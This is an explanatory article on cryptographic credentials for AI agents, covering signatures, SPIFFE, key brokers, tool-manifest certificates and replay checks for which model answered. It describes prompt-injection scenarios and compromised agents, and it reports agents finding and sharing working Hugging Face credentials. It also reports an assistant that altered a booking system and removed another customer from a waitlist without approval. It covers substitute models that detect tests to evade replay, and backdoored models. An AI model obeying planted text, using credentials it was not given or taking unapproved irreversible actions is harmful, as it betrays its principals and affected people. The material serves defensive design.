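# Cryptographic credentials for AI agents that state identity, permitted actions and conditions

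## What an agent credential is and why agents need one

An AI agent is software that uses an AI model to choose and carry out actions through tools, such as a browser or an ordering system, with limited human supervision. An agent credential is data that the agent presents to another system to show who it is or what it may do. A cryptographic credential also carries a signature, which lets the receiving system detect forgery or alteration. Browsers have long used the same technique to check the signed certificates of secure websites. Credentials designed specifically for AI agents, with permitted actions and conditions attached, are recent, and most of the designs are proposals from 2025 and 2026.

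Suppose Company A runs a purchasing agent that orders parts from Supplier B. A is the agent's principal, the organisation on whose behalf it acts. B is the relying party, the service that receives the credential and decides whether to act on the request. The agent's credential has these terms:

- It lasts one hour.
- It allows at most 10 orders, each of at most €2,000 and together at most €10,000.
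- The orders may contain only items from B's catalogue.
- A new delivery address needs a human's approval.
- The agent may pass its authority on once.

The permitted action is placing orders. Most of the other terms are conditions, meaning limits on when, where, how often, up to what amount or with whose approval the agent may do it. Five orders of €2,000 reach the €10,000 total, so the agent can place ten orders only if they average €1,000 or less. These limits provide containment, meaning they restrict the harm a faulty, deceived or stolen agent can do. If B applies the terms correctly, such an agent can place at most €10,000 of unwanted orders before the credential lapses, and no more until someone issues another.

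### Keys, signatures and certificates

To sign anything, the agent needs a key pair, two numbers that a program generates together. The agent keeps the private key and can give the public key to anyone. When the agent signs an order, its software computes the order's hash, a fixed-length number that changes if anyone alters even one character of the order, and then applies the private key to that hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature against the order, but nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature without the private key.

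RSA, one of several signature schemes in use, shows how that is possible. Take 33 as the modulus, 3 as the public key and 7 as the private key, and suppose the order hashes to 4. The agent computes 4⁷ = 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. That is the signature. B computes 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash. Had someone altered the order on the way so that it hashed to 9, the numbers would have disagreed and B would have rejected it. With a modulus this small, anyone can work out the private key by splitting 33 into 3 × 11. Real moduli commonly run to more than 600 digits, and nobody knows a practical way to split those on today's computers. (Real systems also pad the hash before signing, which the toy version leaves out.)

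A matching signature shows that the holder of a certain private key signed this exact order. B also needs a certificate to learn whose key it is. The certificate's issuer, called a certificate authority, might be A's own identity system or an outside company. The issuer establishes that the key belongs to A's purchasing agent, writes the public key and the facts about the agent into one document, and signs that document with its own private key. Most certificates follow X.509, the format that websites use, and some recent drafts add fields to it for an agent's permitted actions.

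B then checks the issuer's signature on the certificate using the issuer's public key, which B has already accepted as a trust anchor. Next, it uses the agent's public key from the certificate to check the agent's signature on the order.

The arrangement depends on the issuer keeping its private key secret, because anyone who copies that key can make valid credentials. Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026) recounts a case that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) cites in its guidelines on the subject. Foreign attackers used a stolen commercial signing key to forge access tokens, the small credentials that software attaches to its requests. The forged tokens had mathematically correct signatures, and the attackers used them to get into government email accounts and take more than 60,000 emails from one agency.

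### Who is asking, and what they may do

Authentication means establishing which agent is making a request, and authorisation means deciding whether that agent may do what it asks. If A's genuine agent orders €4,000 of bearings, the order passes authentication but fails authorisation. An impostor's order for €500 of bolts should fail authentication, even though it is within the terms. One credential can serve both purposes, or the agent can carry a certificate for its identity and a separate token for its permissions.

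Some credentials, called bearer credentials, work for anyone who holds a copy. The most familiar kind is the API key, a long secret string that a customer's software sends with each request. Agents can find such credentials themselves. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* reports that during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI agents discovered working credentials for Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and shared the access information among themselves.

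The alternative is proof of possession. B sends the agent a fresh random number and the agent returns it signed, or the agent signs each order together with the time and the destination. A thief who has copied only the certificate can't do this, because the agent never sends the private key. The random number or time also lets B reject an old signed message that an eavesdropper has recorded and sent again. But proof of possession protects only against a copied credential. If an attacker also copies the private key, or steers the agent that holds it, the proof still succeeds.

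### What changes when the holder is an AI agent

Engineers who write an ordinary script for placing orders decide its steps and can read the code to see what it will do with a credential. An agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, cited a case reported by ABC News in which a user asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant modified the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved the removal, and the assistant could not undo it. A permission limited to the user's own bookings would have stopped the removal, provided that the booking system enforced it. Knowing exactly which assistant was acting would not have prevented either action.

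Mistakes can do more damage when an agent acts quickly. An agent that misreads a stock figure can place all ten of its orders before a human buyer finishes reading the first confirmation, so a limit that depends on someone noticing the error offers little protection within the hour.

Agents can also exist for seconds or indefinitely, and their operators can copy them at scale, according to the Kantara Initiative, an industry body for digital identity, as reported by Biometric Update. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of standards and research, notes that thousands of instances of one agent configuration may run at once. If they all share one key, B can't tell which of them placed an order, and A can't shut out a faulty one without shutting out the rest. An instance that runs for ten minutes doesn't need a credential that lasts a year, and a thief who stole such a credential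 could keep using it after the instance had stopped.

Another risk is prompt injection, text planted in what an agent reads that makes it follow an outsider's instructions. For example, a product description might contain a hidden instruction for purchasing agents to ship their next order to a warehouse in another country. If A's agent obeys, it signs the order with its own key, so every cryptographic check at B passes. The condition that a new address needs a human's approval can still stop the shipment.

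The Australian Signals Directorate and five other national agencies, from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describe a similar invented scenario in their guidance *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all of the agent's privileges. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took every action. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which someone with little authority gets a program with more authority to act for them.

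The agencies advise organisations to give each agent its own cryptographic identity, with its own keys or certificates, and only the permissions its tasks need. They don't consider this sufficient, and in the same guidance they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out a good deal of purchasing.

### Where the proposal came from

Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) shaped much of the current idea of agent credentials in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*. They argued that training agents to behave well would not be enough and that society would also need systems outside the agents, much as road safety needs traffic lights as well as driving lessons.

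Identity binding means authenticating a person or company, then linking that identity to an agent or to its actions. Agents have no legal standing of their own, so when something goes wrong, it must be possible to find a person or company that does. Chan and colleagues compare this to a car's number plate, which leads to a driver through a registry. An intermediary could keep the identity private and release it only to authorised parties, for example in a legal dispute.

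Certification covers the tools for making, verifying and revoking claims about an agent, such as which tools it can access or how much autonomy its user has authorised. Chan and colleagues compared these certificates with the ones websites use to prove ownership of a domain, though they doubted that anyone could yet certify much about an agent's future behaviour. An agent ID would hold the identifier of one running instance together with its certificates. The paper proposed all of this as a research agenda, and one problem it left open was how a relying party can verify that a certificate belongs to the agent instance it is dealing with.

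In February 2026, NIST released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST proposes a demonstration project that would apply existing standards to agents, rather than a new credential design. The candidate standards include OAuth, which governs how software obtains access tokens; OpenID Connect, which adds authentication to OAuth; and SPIFFE, which gives running programs cryptographic identities. NIST also asks the public for input on questions including how an organisation can grant an agent the least privilege it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to limit the damage after a prompt injection succeeds.

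The draft does not cover part of B's problem. Booth and colleagues limited the first phase to agents inside an enterprise, where the organisation controls both the agent and the systems it reaches, and set aside external agents from untrusted sources. A's agent is external to B, and B has to find out whether its source deserves trust. NIST received about 650 emailed responses and has since decided to look at consumer uses as well, according to a talk by its identity lead, Ryan Galluzzo, covered in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. NIST followed with ten design tenets in October 2026, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*.

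### What agents carry today

Current practice falls far short of the credential in the example. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future*, which draws on responses to the concept paper, describes several habits that identity specialists have spent decades trying to end.

When employees let an agent use their login, the service records the employee as the one who acted. If an order goes wrong, nobody can show whether the employee or the agent placed it. Running an agent under the local user account on a work computer causes a similar problem, because the agent can do whatever that user can do, in that user's name.

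Developers also give agents long-lived API keys, often because that is the quickest way to get a prototype working. As NIST points out, a key like this does not prove who is using it and usually gives access to the whole service. People leave these keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. If A's agent used one, a stranger who found it could order anything B sells on A's account, with no €10,000 limit or one-hour expiry, until somebody cancelled the key.

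Replacing the API key with a modern token does not by itself fix overly broad access. Organisations tend to assign permissions by role, and roles accumulate permissions over the years. An agent with broad access may use tools or data that nobody expected it to use, and NIST mentions the deletion of entire datasets and codebases as possible results. NIST also warns that even a tightly limited agent may exploit a vulnerability or find a forgotten credential that gives it more power. So the €10,000 limit holds only if A has not left a stronger key where the agent can read it.

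Asking a human to approve each step is less safe than it looks, because people tire of being asked. Attackers already exploit this by sending login prompts to a victim's phone until the victim taps "allow". If an agent asks too often, its user will also learn to approve requests by reflex. In the example, the agent asks A's staff only before using a new address, which should be rare enough for somebody to read the question.

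NIST's account is a diagnosis by specialists and gives no figures. Otsuka and colleagues repeat an industry figure that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat agents as identities in their own right. They did not measure this themselves, so the shares are a rough indication at best. NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the user or system that operates it. According to the post, existing standards already allow short-lived, narrow credentials with proof of possession, but the standards will need to evolve.

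### What Supplier B has to establish

When an order arrives with a credential of this kind, B has seven questions to answer.

1. Which agent sent it? The certificate ties a public key to A's purchasing agent, but A may have changed the model or the tools behind that key since. Attestation, signed evidence from hardware or a platform about what software is running and where, can narrow the gap.
2. Does the credential permit this action? B's software has to read "orders from the catalogue" in the same sense in which A's software wrote it.
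3. Do the conditions hold at this moment? B can compare a single order with the €2,000 limit directly. For the count of 10 and the €10,000 total it needs a record of earlier orders, and for a new address it needs evidence that a human at A approved.
4. Did the authority come through another agent? A's agent may pass it on once, in a form no wider than its own, which is attenuation. B has to see that the second agent did not widen it or hand it to a third.
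5. Is the credential still good? The hour may be over, or A may have withdrawn the credential early. Such a withdrawal is revocation, and B has to have some way of hearing about it.
6. How much harm can the order do if every check succeeds? An agent under an attacker's influence sends orders with valid signatures.
7. Why should B accept A's issuer at all? B needs the issuer's public key as a trust anchor before the first order arrives, and it may have thousands of customers, each with an issuer of its own.

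## Tying a credential to one agent, its tools and its model

If B receives an order signed with the same key as yesterday's, it knows only that somebody used the same private key. Since yesterday, A may have moved the agent to another machine, started five copies of it, rewritten its instructions, switched it to a cheaper model or given it another tool. The signature would be valid in every case, so whether B is dealing with "the same agent" depends on what that phrase means.

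"The same agent" could mean the same key, the same operator, the same program, or the same running instance, which is one process on one machine and disappears when the process stops. Thousands of instances can run the same program at once. It could also mean the same model with the same tools and system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), which comes closest to meaning that the agent will behave as it did last week. B needs to identify only the operator to collect an unpaid invoice, but it needs to identify the instance to shut out one faulty copy. To decide whether an agent's good record is still relevant, B needs to know about the model and the tools.

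Otsuka and colleagues draw similar distinctions and locate most identity-related weaknesses at the level of the configured agent, where an attacker can inject instructions, steal credentials or misuse tools without altering the underlying model. Most credentials don't cover the configured agent, but Zhou's March 2026 preprint, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a certificate that covers the agent's model and tools. It also proposes a way to check the model by running it again.

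| Technique | What it fixes | What can change without B noticing |
|---|---|---|
| API key | Possession of a secret | The holder, machine, program, model and tools |
| Certificate with proof of possession | The key, and the operator if the issuer checked it | Where the key is and which software uses it |
| SPIFFE certificate | A program with registered properties, on a machine the issuer has checked | The system prompt, a model reached over the network, tools added while running |
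| Key held in hardware | One key on one device | The software that asks the device to sign |
| Zhou's certificate | The declared model and tool list | The system prompt, and the code behind a closed-source tool |
| Replay check | The model behind the answers, within a margin of error | Behaviour on prompts that nobody checked |

### Certifying a running program with SPIFFE

In SPIFFE, a standard on NIST's candidate list, each piece of software is called a workload and has a name such as `spiffe://company-a/purchasing-agent`. Here `company-a` identifies the trust domain, which is everything that one organisation or department certifies under its own root keys.

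A program normally needs one secret, such as a password, to obtain another, and somebody has to put that first secret on the machine. SPIFFE removes the need for it. The cloud platform vouches for the machine, and the machine's operating system vouches for the process. SPIFFE's *SPIRE Concepts* describes how this works in SPIRE, a production-ready implementation of the standard. For A's purchasing agent on Amazon's cloud, the steps would be these:

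1. A's administrators start a SPIRE server, which acts as the issuer. By default it generates a certificate and signs it with its own key, and this becomes the trust anchor for A's trust domain.
2. The administrators register the purchasing agent. The entry pairs its SPIFFE name with selectors, the properties a process must have to receive that name. A selector might be the user account the process runs under, its service account in Kubernetes (a system that runs packaged programs across many machines), or the hash of the package it started from.
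3. A helper program starts on the machine where the agent will run. It fetches an identity document for that machine from Amazon and passes it to the server, which asks Amazon whether the document is valid. This step is node attestation. On other machines, the proof can be a private key in a security chip or a join token that expires as soon as the helper has used it.
4. The server issues the helper a certificate of its own and sends it the entries for the workloads it may serve. The helper requests certificates for those workloads, the server signs them, and the helper stores them.
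5. The purchasing agent starts and asks the helper for its identity over a local connection, without presenting any password. The helper asks the operating system which process is calling, looks up that process's properties and compares them with the selectors. This step is workload attestation.
6. If the properties match, the helper gives the agent its certificate, the matching private key and a trust bundle, the set of issuer certificates with which the agent can check others.

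(SPIRE's own name for the helper is "agent", though it contains no AI model.)

The agent can then open a connection with mutual TLS. TLS is the protocol behind secure websites, where usually only the website presents a certificate, but in mutual TLS both sides present one. Each side checks the issuer's signature against its trust bundle, checks that the name is one it expects, and gets proof of possession through a fresh signature over this connection's data. The two sides also agree on encryption keys for the rest of the connection. This works without further setup inside A's trust domain, for example between the agent and A's stock database. B would first need A's trust bundle, which SPIFFE can supply through an exchange between organisations called federation.

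The certificates are short-lived, and SPIRE replaces them automatically. *Workload Identity*, a page by the certificate software vendor SecureW2, gives the default lifetime as one hour, which administrators can change. An attacker who steals a certificate and its key therefore has at most about an hour to use them, unless the attacker can keep fetching new ones.

Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE and a related internet standards effort as the most mature option for authenticating agents, and report that the payments company Block runs them in production. What a SPIFFE certificate identifies depends on the selectors. If A registers only a user account, any program running under that account qualifies as the purchasing agent. Registering the package's hash excludes modified packages, but the hash does not cover a model that runs in a provider's data centre, as models often do. Nor does it cover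 any system prompt that the agent loads from a database at startup, or any tools that it picks up while running.

The certificate may not identify an instance either. Otsuka and colleagues write that this kind of identity distinguishes thousands of simultaneous instances, but SPIFFE's definitions allow one workload to comprise many running instances on many machines. The workload's certificate carries a single name. Because the helper supplies certificates from its store, two copies on one machine that match the same entry receive the same certificate. To shut out one copy and leave the other running, A has to register them separately.

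Mutual TLS also identifies only the party at the other end of one connection. If a gateway ends B's encrypted connection, the ordering system behind it does not receive the agent's certificate. Otsuka and colleagues propose a remedy in AIMS, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardises internet protocols. The agent signs every request, including its address, the time and a random number, so the proof stays with the order when the gateway forwards it. The draft's security considerations section was still a placeholder in April 2026.

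### Keeping the private key away from the model

In the last step of the SPIRE procedure, the helper gives the private key to the agent's process. This is routine for a web server, but in an agent's process, a model's output determines what is read and sent. If the agent can open files or run commands, an attacker can plant text on a web page telling it to find the key and paste it into a message. SPIFFE relies on the operator to isolate workloads well enough that one can't steal another's credentials, but that isolation doesn't stop a workload from giving away its own key.

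In *Agent Authenticator*, Ganesan (2026) lists five incidents from 2025 and 2026 in which attackers stole or misused credentials belonging to coding agents or developers. In one, malicious versions of the software package Nx gathered 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, partly by running AI tools already installed there to search for secrets. Ganesan also cites a survey by the security company Astrix of 5,205 open-source servers for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Astrix found that 88% of the servers need credentials and 53% rely on static API keys or personal access tokens, which are bearer credentials.

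One way to protect a secret is to give it to a broker, a separate program that acts for the agent. Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) describe such a broker in *CapSeal* and built a prototype. Suppose the broker holds A's API key for B's ordering system. The agent opens a session and requests a handle that permits one kind of request, such as sending a correctly formatted order to B's order address. If its policy allows this, the broker issues the handle, and the agent uses it to submit an order. The broker checks that the handle belongs to this session and has not expired, that the message is new, and that the destination and format are within the permitted scope. It then adds the API key, sends the request itself and removes any credentials from the reply before passing it to the agent.

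For SSH, a protocol for running commands on remote machines, Jin and colleagues chose to have the broker run the approved command itself rather than let the agent ask it for signatures, because an agent that can get a signature on anything still has a great deal of power. An agent also has that power when its private key is in a security chip that signs whatever the agent sends.

Jin and colleagues tested the prototype with scripted attacks. When prompts tried to extract an API key used for web requests, both comparison systems leaked it in every trial and CapSeal never did. This result follows almost directly from the design, since only the comparison systems gave the agent the key. The other attack tests are less informative because no system, with or without CapSeal, leaked an SSH key or allowed a request or command outside its permitted scope. The experiments therefore provide no evidence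 that CapSeal's limits on use stopped anything that would otherwise have happened.

The broker added a median of only 0.149 milliseconds to a web request and 0.208 milliseconds to an SSH command, over 500 timed trials of each. Jin and colleagues' threat model excludes an attacker with administrator rights on the machine, who could read the broker's memory.

Ganesan's Agent Authenticator keeps the keys in secure hardware and uses the same logic as passkeys, the key pairs people use to log in to websites without a password. When a person uses a passkey, the browser determines which website the signature is for, so a convincing fake site can't obtain a signature that works on the real site. Ganesan's design gives the browser's role to the runtime, the software that launches the agent and owns its network connections. The runtime reads the destination from the live TLS connection, so the model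 can request an action but can't choose the destination that goes into the signature.

A service outside the agent's user account controls a separate key for each agent at each relying party. To log in to relying party B, the service signs B's fresh challenge together with B's address, the requested action, a reference to limits that a human has signed, and a counter that rises with every use. If B receives a counter that has not risen, it treats the key as cloned and revokes it. The service has no key for the address of an imitation of B's website, so it can't log in there if planted text leads the agent to it.

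B also learns how well A protects the key, on a scale of four assurance levels:

- AL0 means that the key exists only in software.
- AL1 means that it is in the operating system's key store, without hardware isolation, or that the agent has only a cloud workload identity.
- AL2 means that it is in dedicated secure hardware, such as a security chip.
- AL3 means that it is in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor, which also isolates the agent's code.

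B could demand AL2 for any order above €1,000, say, without having to understand every manufacturer's attestation format.

Ganesan has not built a full version of Agent Authenticator and reports no measurements. He judges that it would have blocked three of the five incidents and contained the other two, but nobody has tested it against them. He also points out that most desktop operating systems can't prove which process asked for a signature, even if hardware prevents the key from being copied. The service has to rely on a software check that it launched the requesting process, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat that check. A manipulated agent can also still misuse any service where it has a key and permission.

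### Putting the model and tools into the certificate

Neither kind of key custody stops the agent itself from changing. Under MCP an agent can discover new tools while it runs, and Zhou's proposal deals with exactly this. It extends an X.509 certificate with fields that describe what the agent consists of. The full list is:

- identifiers for the agent and for its parent, the party that issued the certificate;
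- the agent's public key;
- the model's provider, name and version;
- a skills manifest, which gives each tool's identifier, version, hash and permissions;
- trust constraints, which cap the sensitivity of the credentials the agent may use, its request rate, how far it may delegate and which models may be used;
- a reproducibility commitment, which states how closely the agent's answers should match if someone runs the model again;
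- the start and end of the certificate's validity;
- the parent's signature over all of this.

To make the manifest easy to compare, software sorts the tool entries, encodes them in a standard form and computes one SHA-256 hash over the result. SHA-256 is a widely used hash function that produces a 256-bit number, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different lists with the same one. In simplified notation:

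H_cert = SHA-256(sorted list of tool, version, tool hash, permissions)

When the agent asks for access, a verifier computes the same hash, H_now, over the tools the agent has at that moment. It allows access only if H_now = H_cert, the signatures are valid up to a trusted root, the trust constraints are met and nobody has revoked the certificate.

Zhou leaves conversations, memories and user instructions out of the hash because they change with every interaction, while the tool list should change rarely and only with permission. A successful prompt injection therefore does not change the hash. The certificate also has no field for the system prompt, so A could rewrite the agent's standing instructions without losing access.

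### An agent that gains a web browser

Zhou's leading example is a coding agent that gains a web browser from a plugin marketplace after it has been certified. Suppose the same happens to A's purchasing agent. A certified the agent with two tools, one for searching B's catalogue and one for placing orders, and an employee later adds a browser so that it can compare prices.

The agent can now read any page on the internet, including pages with planted instructions, and it can send A's data to any site. Its key has not changed, and its SPIFFE certificate remains valid because the process still has the properties that A registered.

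Under Zhou's rule, the manifest now has three entries and a different hash, so the verifier refuses the agent's next request for access to the ordering system. The agent stays locked out until a person or organisation with authority approves the new list and the issuer signs a new certificate. Somebody at A therefore has to decide whether to allow the browser. If that person approves it without much thought, the new certificate is as valid as the old one and B sees nothing wrong.

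The check happens only when the agent requests access, and reading public web pages requires no credential, so the agent could use the browser and pick up planted instructions before the next check. In Zhou's prototype, tool calls pass through a gateway that can refuse a tool missing from the manifest, which prevents this as long as the browser can't bypass the gateway.

Zhou's published algorithm is also weaker than the paper's formal security property, which states that once the tools change, access stays denied. The algorithm checks only the tools present at the time of the request, so an agent that used the browser and then removed it would pass. To satisfy the property, the verifier would have to keep a record of earlier mismatches.

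Some tools make the manifest nearly meaningless. If A had certified the agent with a tool for running arbitrary code, the agent could write a few lines of code to fetch web pages without changing the hash. Zhou acknowledges that knowing an agent can run code is not enough to predict which code it will run. For such tools, he proposes confining the code or monitoring the agent as it works.

### Who reports the tools, and how often they change

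Comparing hashes works only if the verifier has the agent's real tool list. Zhou's proof relies on it being hard to find two lists with the same hash, and it also assumes that the verifier is hashing the true list. But his threat model allows an attacker to take over agents. If agents supply their own lists, a compromised agent that has gained a browser since last week can submit last week's list, and the hashes will match.

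The list of tools therefore has to come from something the agent can't influence. A could run a gateway that handles every tool call and reports the tools it offers. Hardware attestation could also cover that gateway, giving B evidence of which software produced the report. Without that evidence B has to take A's word, which may be good enough if A has agreed to pay for whatever its agent orders, since A then bears the cost of a false report.

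Closed-source tools are a further problem. For an open-source tool, the manifest contains a hash of the source code, so altered code produces a different hash. For a closed-source tool, Zhou hashes the public description (its name, version, and input and output formats), so the vendor can change the code without changing the hash. Zhou suggests that rerunning the agent would reveal such changes if they affect its behaviour. Rerunning would not reveal, for example, that the vendor of a price-comparison tool had started keeping a copy of every query, because the agent would receive the same prices as before.

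A harmless bug fix in any tool also changes the hash and locks the agent out. Zhou estimates that an agent with ten tools, each updated weekly, needs about 520 certificate operations a year. He calls this negligible because each takes under 100 microseconds of computing time. But his first requirement is that a human or organisation explicitly authorises every change. If someone at A spent five minutes on each update, the work would take about 43 hours a year for one agent. If a vendor updated a tool overnight, A's orders would also stop until someone approved the change.

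Zhou suggests reducing the burden by letting the manifest accept a range of versions, such as any 2.x release of a search tool, or by renewing certificates automatically. Both weaken the check. A range can spare A the reissues only if the check ignores the exact code, in which case a malicious 2.x release also passes. Attackers have used updates this way. The Shai-Hulud worm, one of Ganesan's incidents, stole publishing tokens and inserted itself into new versions of its victims' software packages.

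### Checking which model answered

The certificate's statement of which model the agent uses can also be false. An attacker who controls the agent could send its prompts to a different model and sign the answers with the genuine key, and the signatures would still be valid.

Hardware attestation can prove which model ran, but Zhou notes that most commercial model services don't offer it. Another design, BAID, produces a cryptographic proof of the model's entire computation, which Zhou says takes about 120 seconds per interaction. Zhou instead proposes replay, in which a verifier runs the declared model on a recorded input with the same settings and compares the result with the original answer. To stop a compromised agent from inventing a convenient input afterwards, the sender and the agent both sign a hash of the input when it is sent.

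Zhou's main measure of similarity is the share of character positions at which two answers agree. "Order 12" and "Order 15" agree at seven of eight positions and score 0.875. One extra word near the beginning can lower the score sharply, because it shifts everything after it. An answer passes if its score reaches a set threshold.

Suppose a substitute model gives a failing answer on a share p of all prompts. The chance that it passes one randomly chosen check is 1 − p, and the chance that it passes n independent checks is (1 − p)^n. If all n checks passed, the verifier can rule out any p so large that this result would have had a probability below some small α. Setting (1 − p)^n = α and solving for p gives the bound:

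p ≤ 1 − α^(1/n)

With 100 passed checks and α = 0.05 (95% confidence), the bound is 1 − 0.05^(0.01), or about 3%. At 99% confidence, the bound is 4.5% for 100 checks and 37% for ten. Zhou calls this the Bounded Divergence Theorem, which is a standard statistical confidence limit applied to model answers.

The bound holds only if the agent can't predict the checks. If it recognises a test, it can use the declared model for that prompt and the substitute for everything else, and then 100 passes are no evidence of which model does its real work. It would be safer to choose real interactions at random, after the agent has committed to its answers, than to send it a fixed set of test prompts every Monday. The checked prompts also have to resemble the ones that matter, so a bound from testing A's agent on catalogue searches doesn't apply to payments.

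Even a valid 3% bound on how often the model diverges leaves room for a targeted attack, because the rare divergences could be the harmful ones. A substitute model that misbehaves on one prompt in a thousand, perhaps whenever a certain supplier's name appears, would pass 100 random checks about 90% of the time.

### What Zhou measured

Replay also requires an honest model to give roughly the same answer twice. Zhou tested this on nine models from seven providers, repeating each prompt ten times at the setting that minimises randomness. The paper describes 100 prompts, but its total of 5,400 calls is consistent with only 60. Two answers from the same model scored 0.538 on average, compared with 0.114 for answers from different models. Same-model scores varied widely, with Claude Haiku 4.5 at 0.987 and Kimi K2.5 at 0.169, not much above the average for different models.

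These results are hard to reconcile with how Zhou uses them. His figures imply that, at the best threshold for character matching, the rate at which honest models fail and the rate at which substitutes pass add up to about 43%. His proof that replay catches substitutes assumes that a substitute passes at most 2% of checks. On that assumption, honest models, pooled across the study, would fail about 41% of checks, and a model with that failure rate would pass ten in a row about once in 200 attempts. The bound in his proof applies only when every check passes, so it is useful in practice mainly for models as repeatable as Claude Haiku 4.5. For prose, Zhou lowers the threshold to 0.10 and describes the average score between different models as well below that, but the average is 0.114, so a typical answer from the wrong model would pass.

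Zhou also trained hidden backdoors into three small open models and tested whether replay could detect the change. With ten checks, the detection rate averaged 99.1%. The altered models were easy to catch because their answers differed from the originals' on nearly every prompt. Zhou leaves open whether replay would detect stealthier substitutions.

When several agents work in sequence, an agent whose model nobody can check undermines the evidence for the agents after it. If a forecasting agent tells A's purchasing agent to order 500 bearings, replay can confirm that the purchasing agent processed that instruction faithfully, but not whether the forecast came from the declared model. Zhou recommends putting the most repeatable models in the middle of such chains, or adding a human check after an agent that nobody can verify.

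The remaining figures are also Zhou's own measurements. Checking a certificate chain took 97 microseconds. All the checks and record-keeping for one tool call took about 0.62 milliseconds, or 0.1% to 1.2% of a typical call. In a test with five agents and real model calls, the checks and record-keeping added about 10 milliseconds to a run of roughly 60 seconds, hence Zhou's headline figure of under 0.02% overhead. The system detected all seven attacks that Zhou staged and raised no false alarms in 90 clean runs.

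The 10 milliseconds can't include rerunning the models, since the original run takes about a minute. Zhou argues elsewhere in the paper that fully verifying an agent with unrestricted tools takes at least as much computing as the agent's original work. To keep the overhead low, an operator can therefore replay only a small sample of the answers.

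## Writing permitted actions into a credential

Once B knows which agent sent an order, it must check whether A allowed that agent to place it. A can list the permitted actions in the agent's identity certificate, put them in a separate signed document, or keep them in an outside policy that the certificate identifies. A allows up to ten orders in an hour, worth up to €2,000 each and €10,000 in total, only from B's catalogue, and requires a human to approve any new address. Some of the three designs preserve these terms much better than others.

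### A list of actions inside the certificate

Sharif (2026), in *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity*, proposes an extension called AgentIdentity. An extension is an extra block of data in an ordinary X.509 certificate, and the issuer's signature covers it along with everything else. The July 2026 version has nine fields, which A could fill in like this:

| Field | What it holds | Value for A's agent |
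|---|---|---|
| agentVersion | Version of the extension's layout | 1 |
| trustLevel | Highest level of authority, from 0 to 4 | 3 |
| capabilities | Names of permitted actions | `purchase` |
| ownerOrganization | Organisation accountable for the agent | Company A |
| platformIdentifier | Software that manages the agent | A's agent platform |
| maxDelegationDepth (optional) | How many times agents may pass the authority on | 1 |
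| killSwitchURI (optional) | Address for an emergency stop | An address at A |
| agentClass (optional) | Line of work, as a number | 9 (procurement) |
| signingKeyHash (optional) | Hash of a separate key for signing messages | Omitted |

The one-hour limit doesn't need a field, because every X.509 certificate has a start and an end time. But there is no field for an amount, a number of orders, a catalogue or an approval. B learns that the agent may purchase, and has no way of learning from the certificate that A wanted to stop it at €2,000. (A further extension in the same draft can confine an agent to regions such as the EU or the UK, which is no help with any of A's terms.)

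Capability names consist of up to 64 lowercase letters, digits and underscores. Sharif's examples include `read_data`, `deploy` and `pay`. The name `pay` does not restrict the recipient, source account or amount, so it covers both a €5 payment to a regular supplier and a €500,000 payment to a stranger. A name could include a limit, such as `purchase_max_2000_eur`. This would satisfy the spelling rules, but only software programmed to recognise that particular name would apply the limit.

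Even the plain names may not match between systems. Sharif requests a public registry for agent classes but not for capability names, so A's issuer may write `purchase` where B's software expects `place_order`. The issuer has to check the names' spelling but not their meaning, which Sharif leaves to the relying party and the platform that manages the agent.

*AGTP Agent Certificate Extension* (Hood, 2026) also puts a list of permissions in the certificate, for use with Hood's proposed Agent Transfer Protocol (AGTP). A gateway reads the list once, when the agent connects. The agent then declares in each request which permissions it is using, and the gateway refuses any request that declares a permission not on the list. This is quick because the gateway never has to open the request itself, but it means that B's ordering system still has to check that the request does what the agent declared.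 Hood is stricter than Sharif about issuing, since the issuer must first compare the list with the permissions in the agent's registration record.

### Trust levels 0 to 4

Sharif's trust levels put an upper limit on what an agent may do. Each level includes everything below it:

- Level 0 (Unknown) covers observation, such as reading, listing and monitoring.
- Level 1 (Registered) adds searching, summarising and sending alerts.
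- Level 2 (Verified) adds actions that change something, such as creating records, sending messages and calling other services.
- Level 3 (Trusted) adds payments, transfers, purchases and approval of purchase orders.
- Level 4 (Critical) adds deploying software, deleting things and making large payments, all of which need a human's approval each time.

For every request, B has to check that the action is on the agent's capability list and that the agent's level is high enough for that category of action. An agent at level 3 with only `read_data` can't buy anything, and neither can an agent at level 1 with `purchase`.

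The sample certificate in Sharif's draft fails these tests. It describes a procurement agent with the capabilities `purchase` and `approve_po` but gives it level 2, so a relying party that followed the rules would reject every purchase. This is probably a slip, but a real issuer could make the same one, and the issuing procedure doesn't require issuers to check for it.

The categories also overlap. An order that A's agent sends to B's website is both a purchase, which needs level 3, and a call to another service, which needs only level 2, so B's developers have to decide which test applies. The draft also gives no minimum amount for a `large_payment`, which needs human approval at level 4.

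No trust level requires anyone to test how the agent behaves, although the levels' names sound like judgements about its character. Level 2 requires "additional verification", which may include sanctions screening or checks on the owner, but no particular check is compulsory. Level 3 requires the owner to have explicitly authorised financial operations. Sharif also tells relying parties not to accept another organisation's trust levels or capabilities unless they have explicitly configured their systems to do so.

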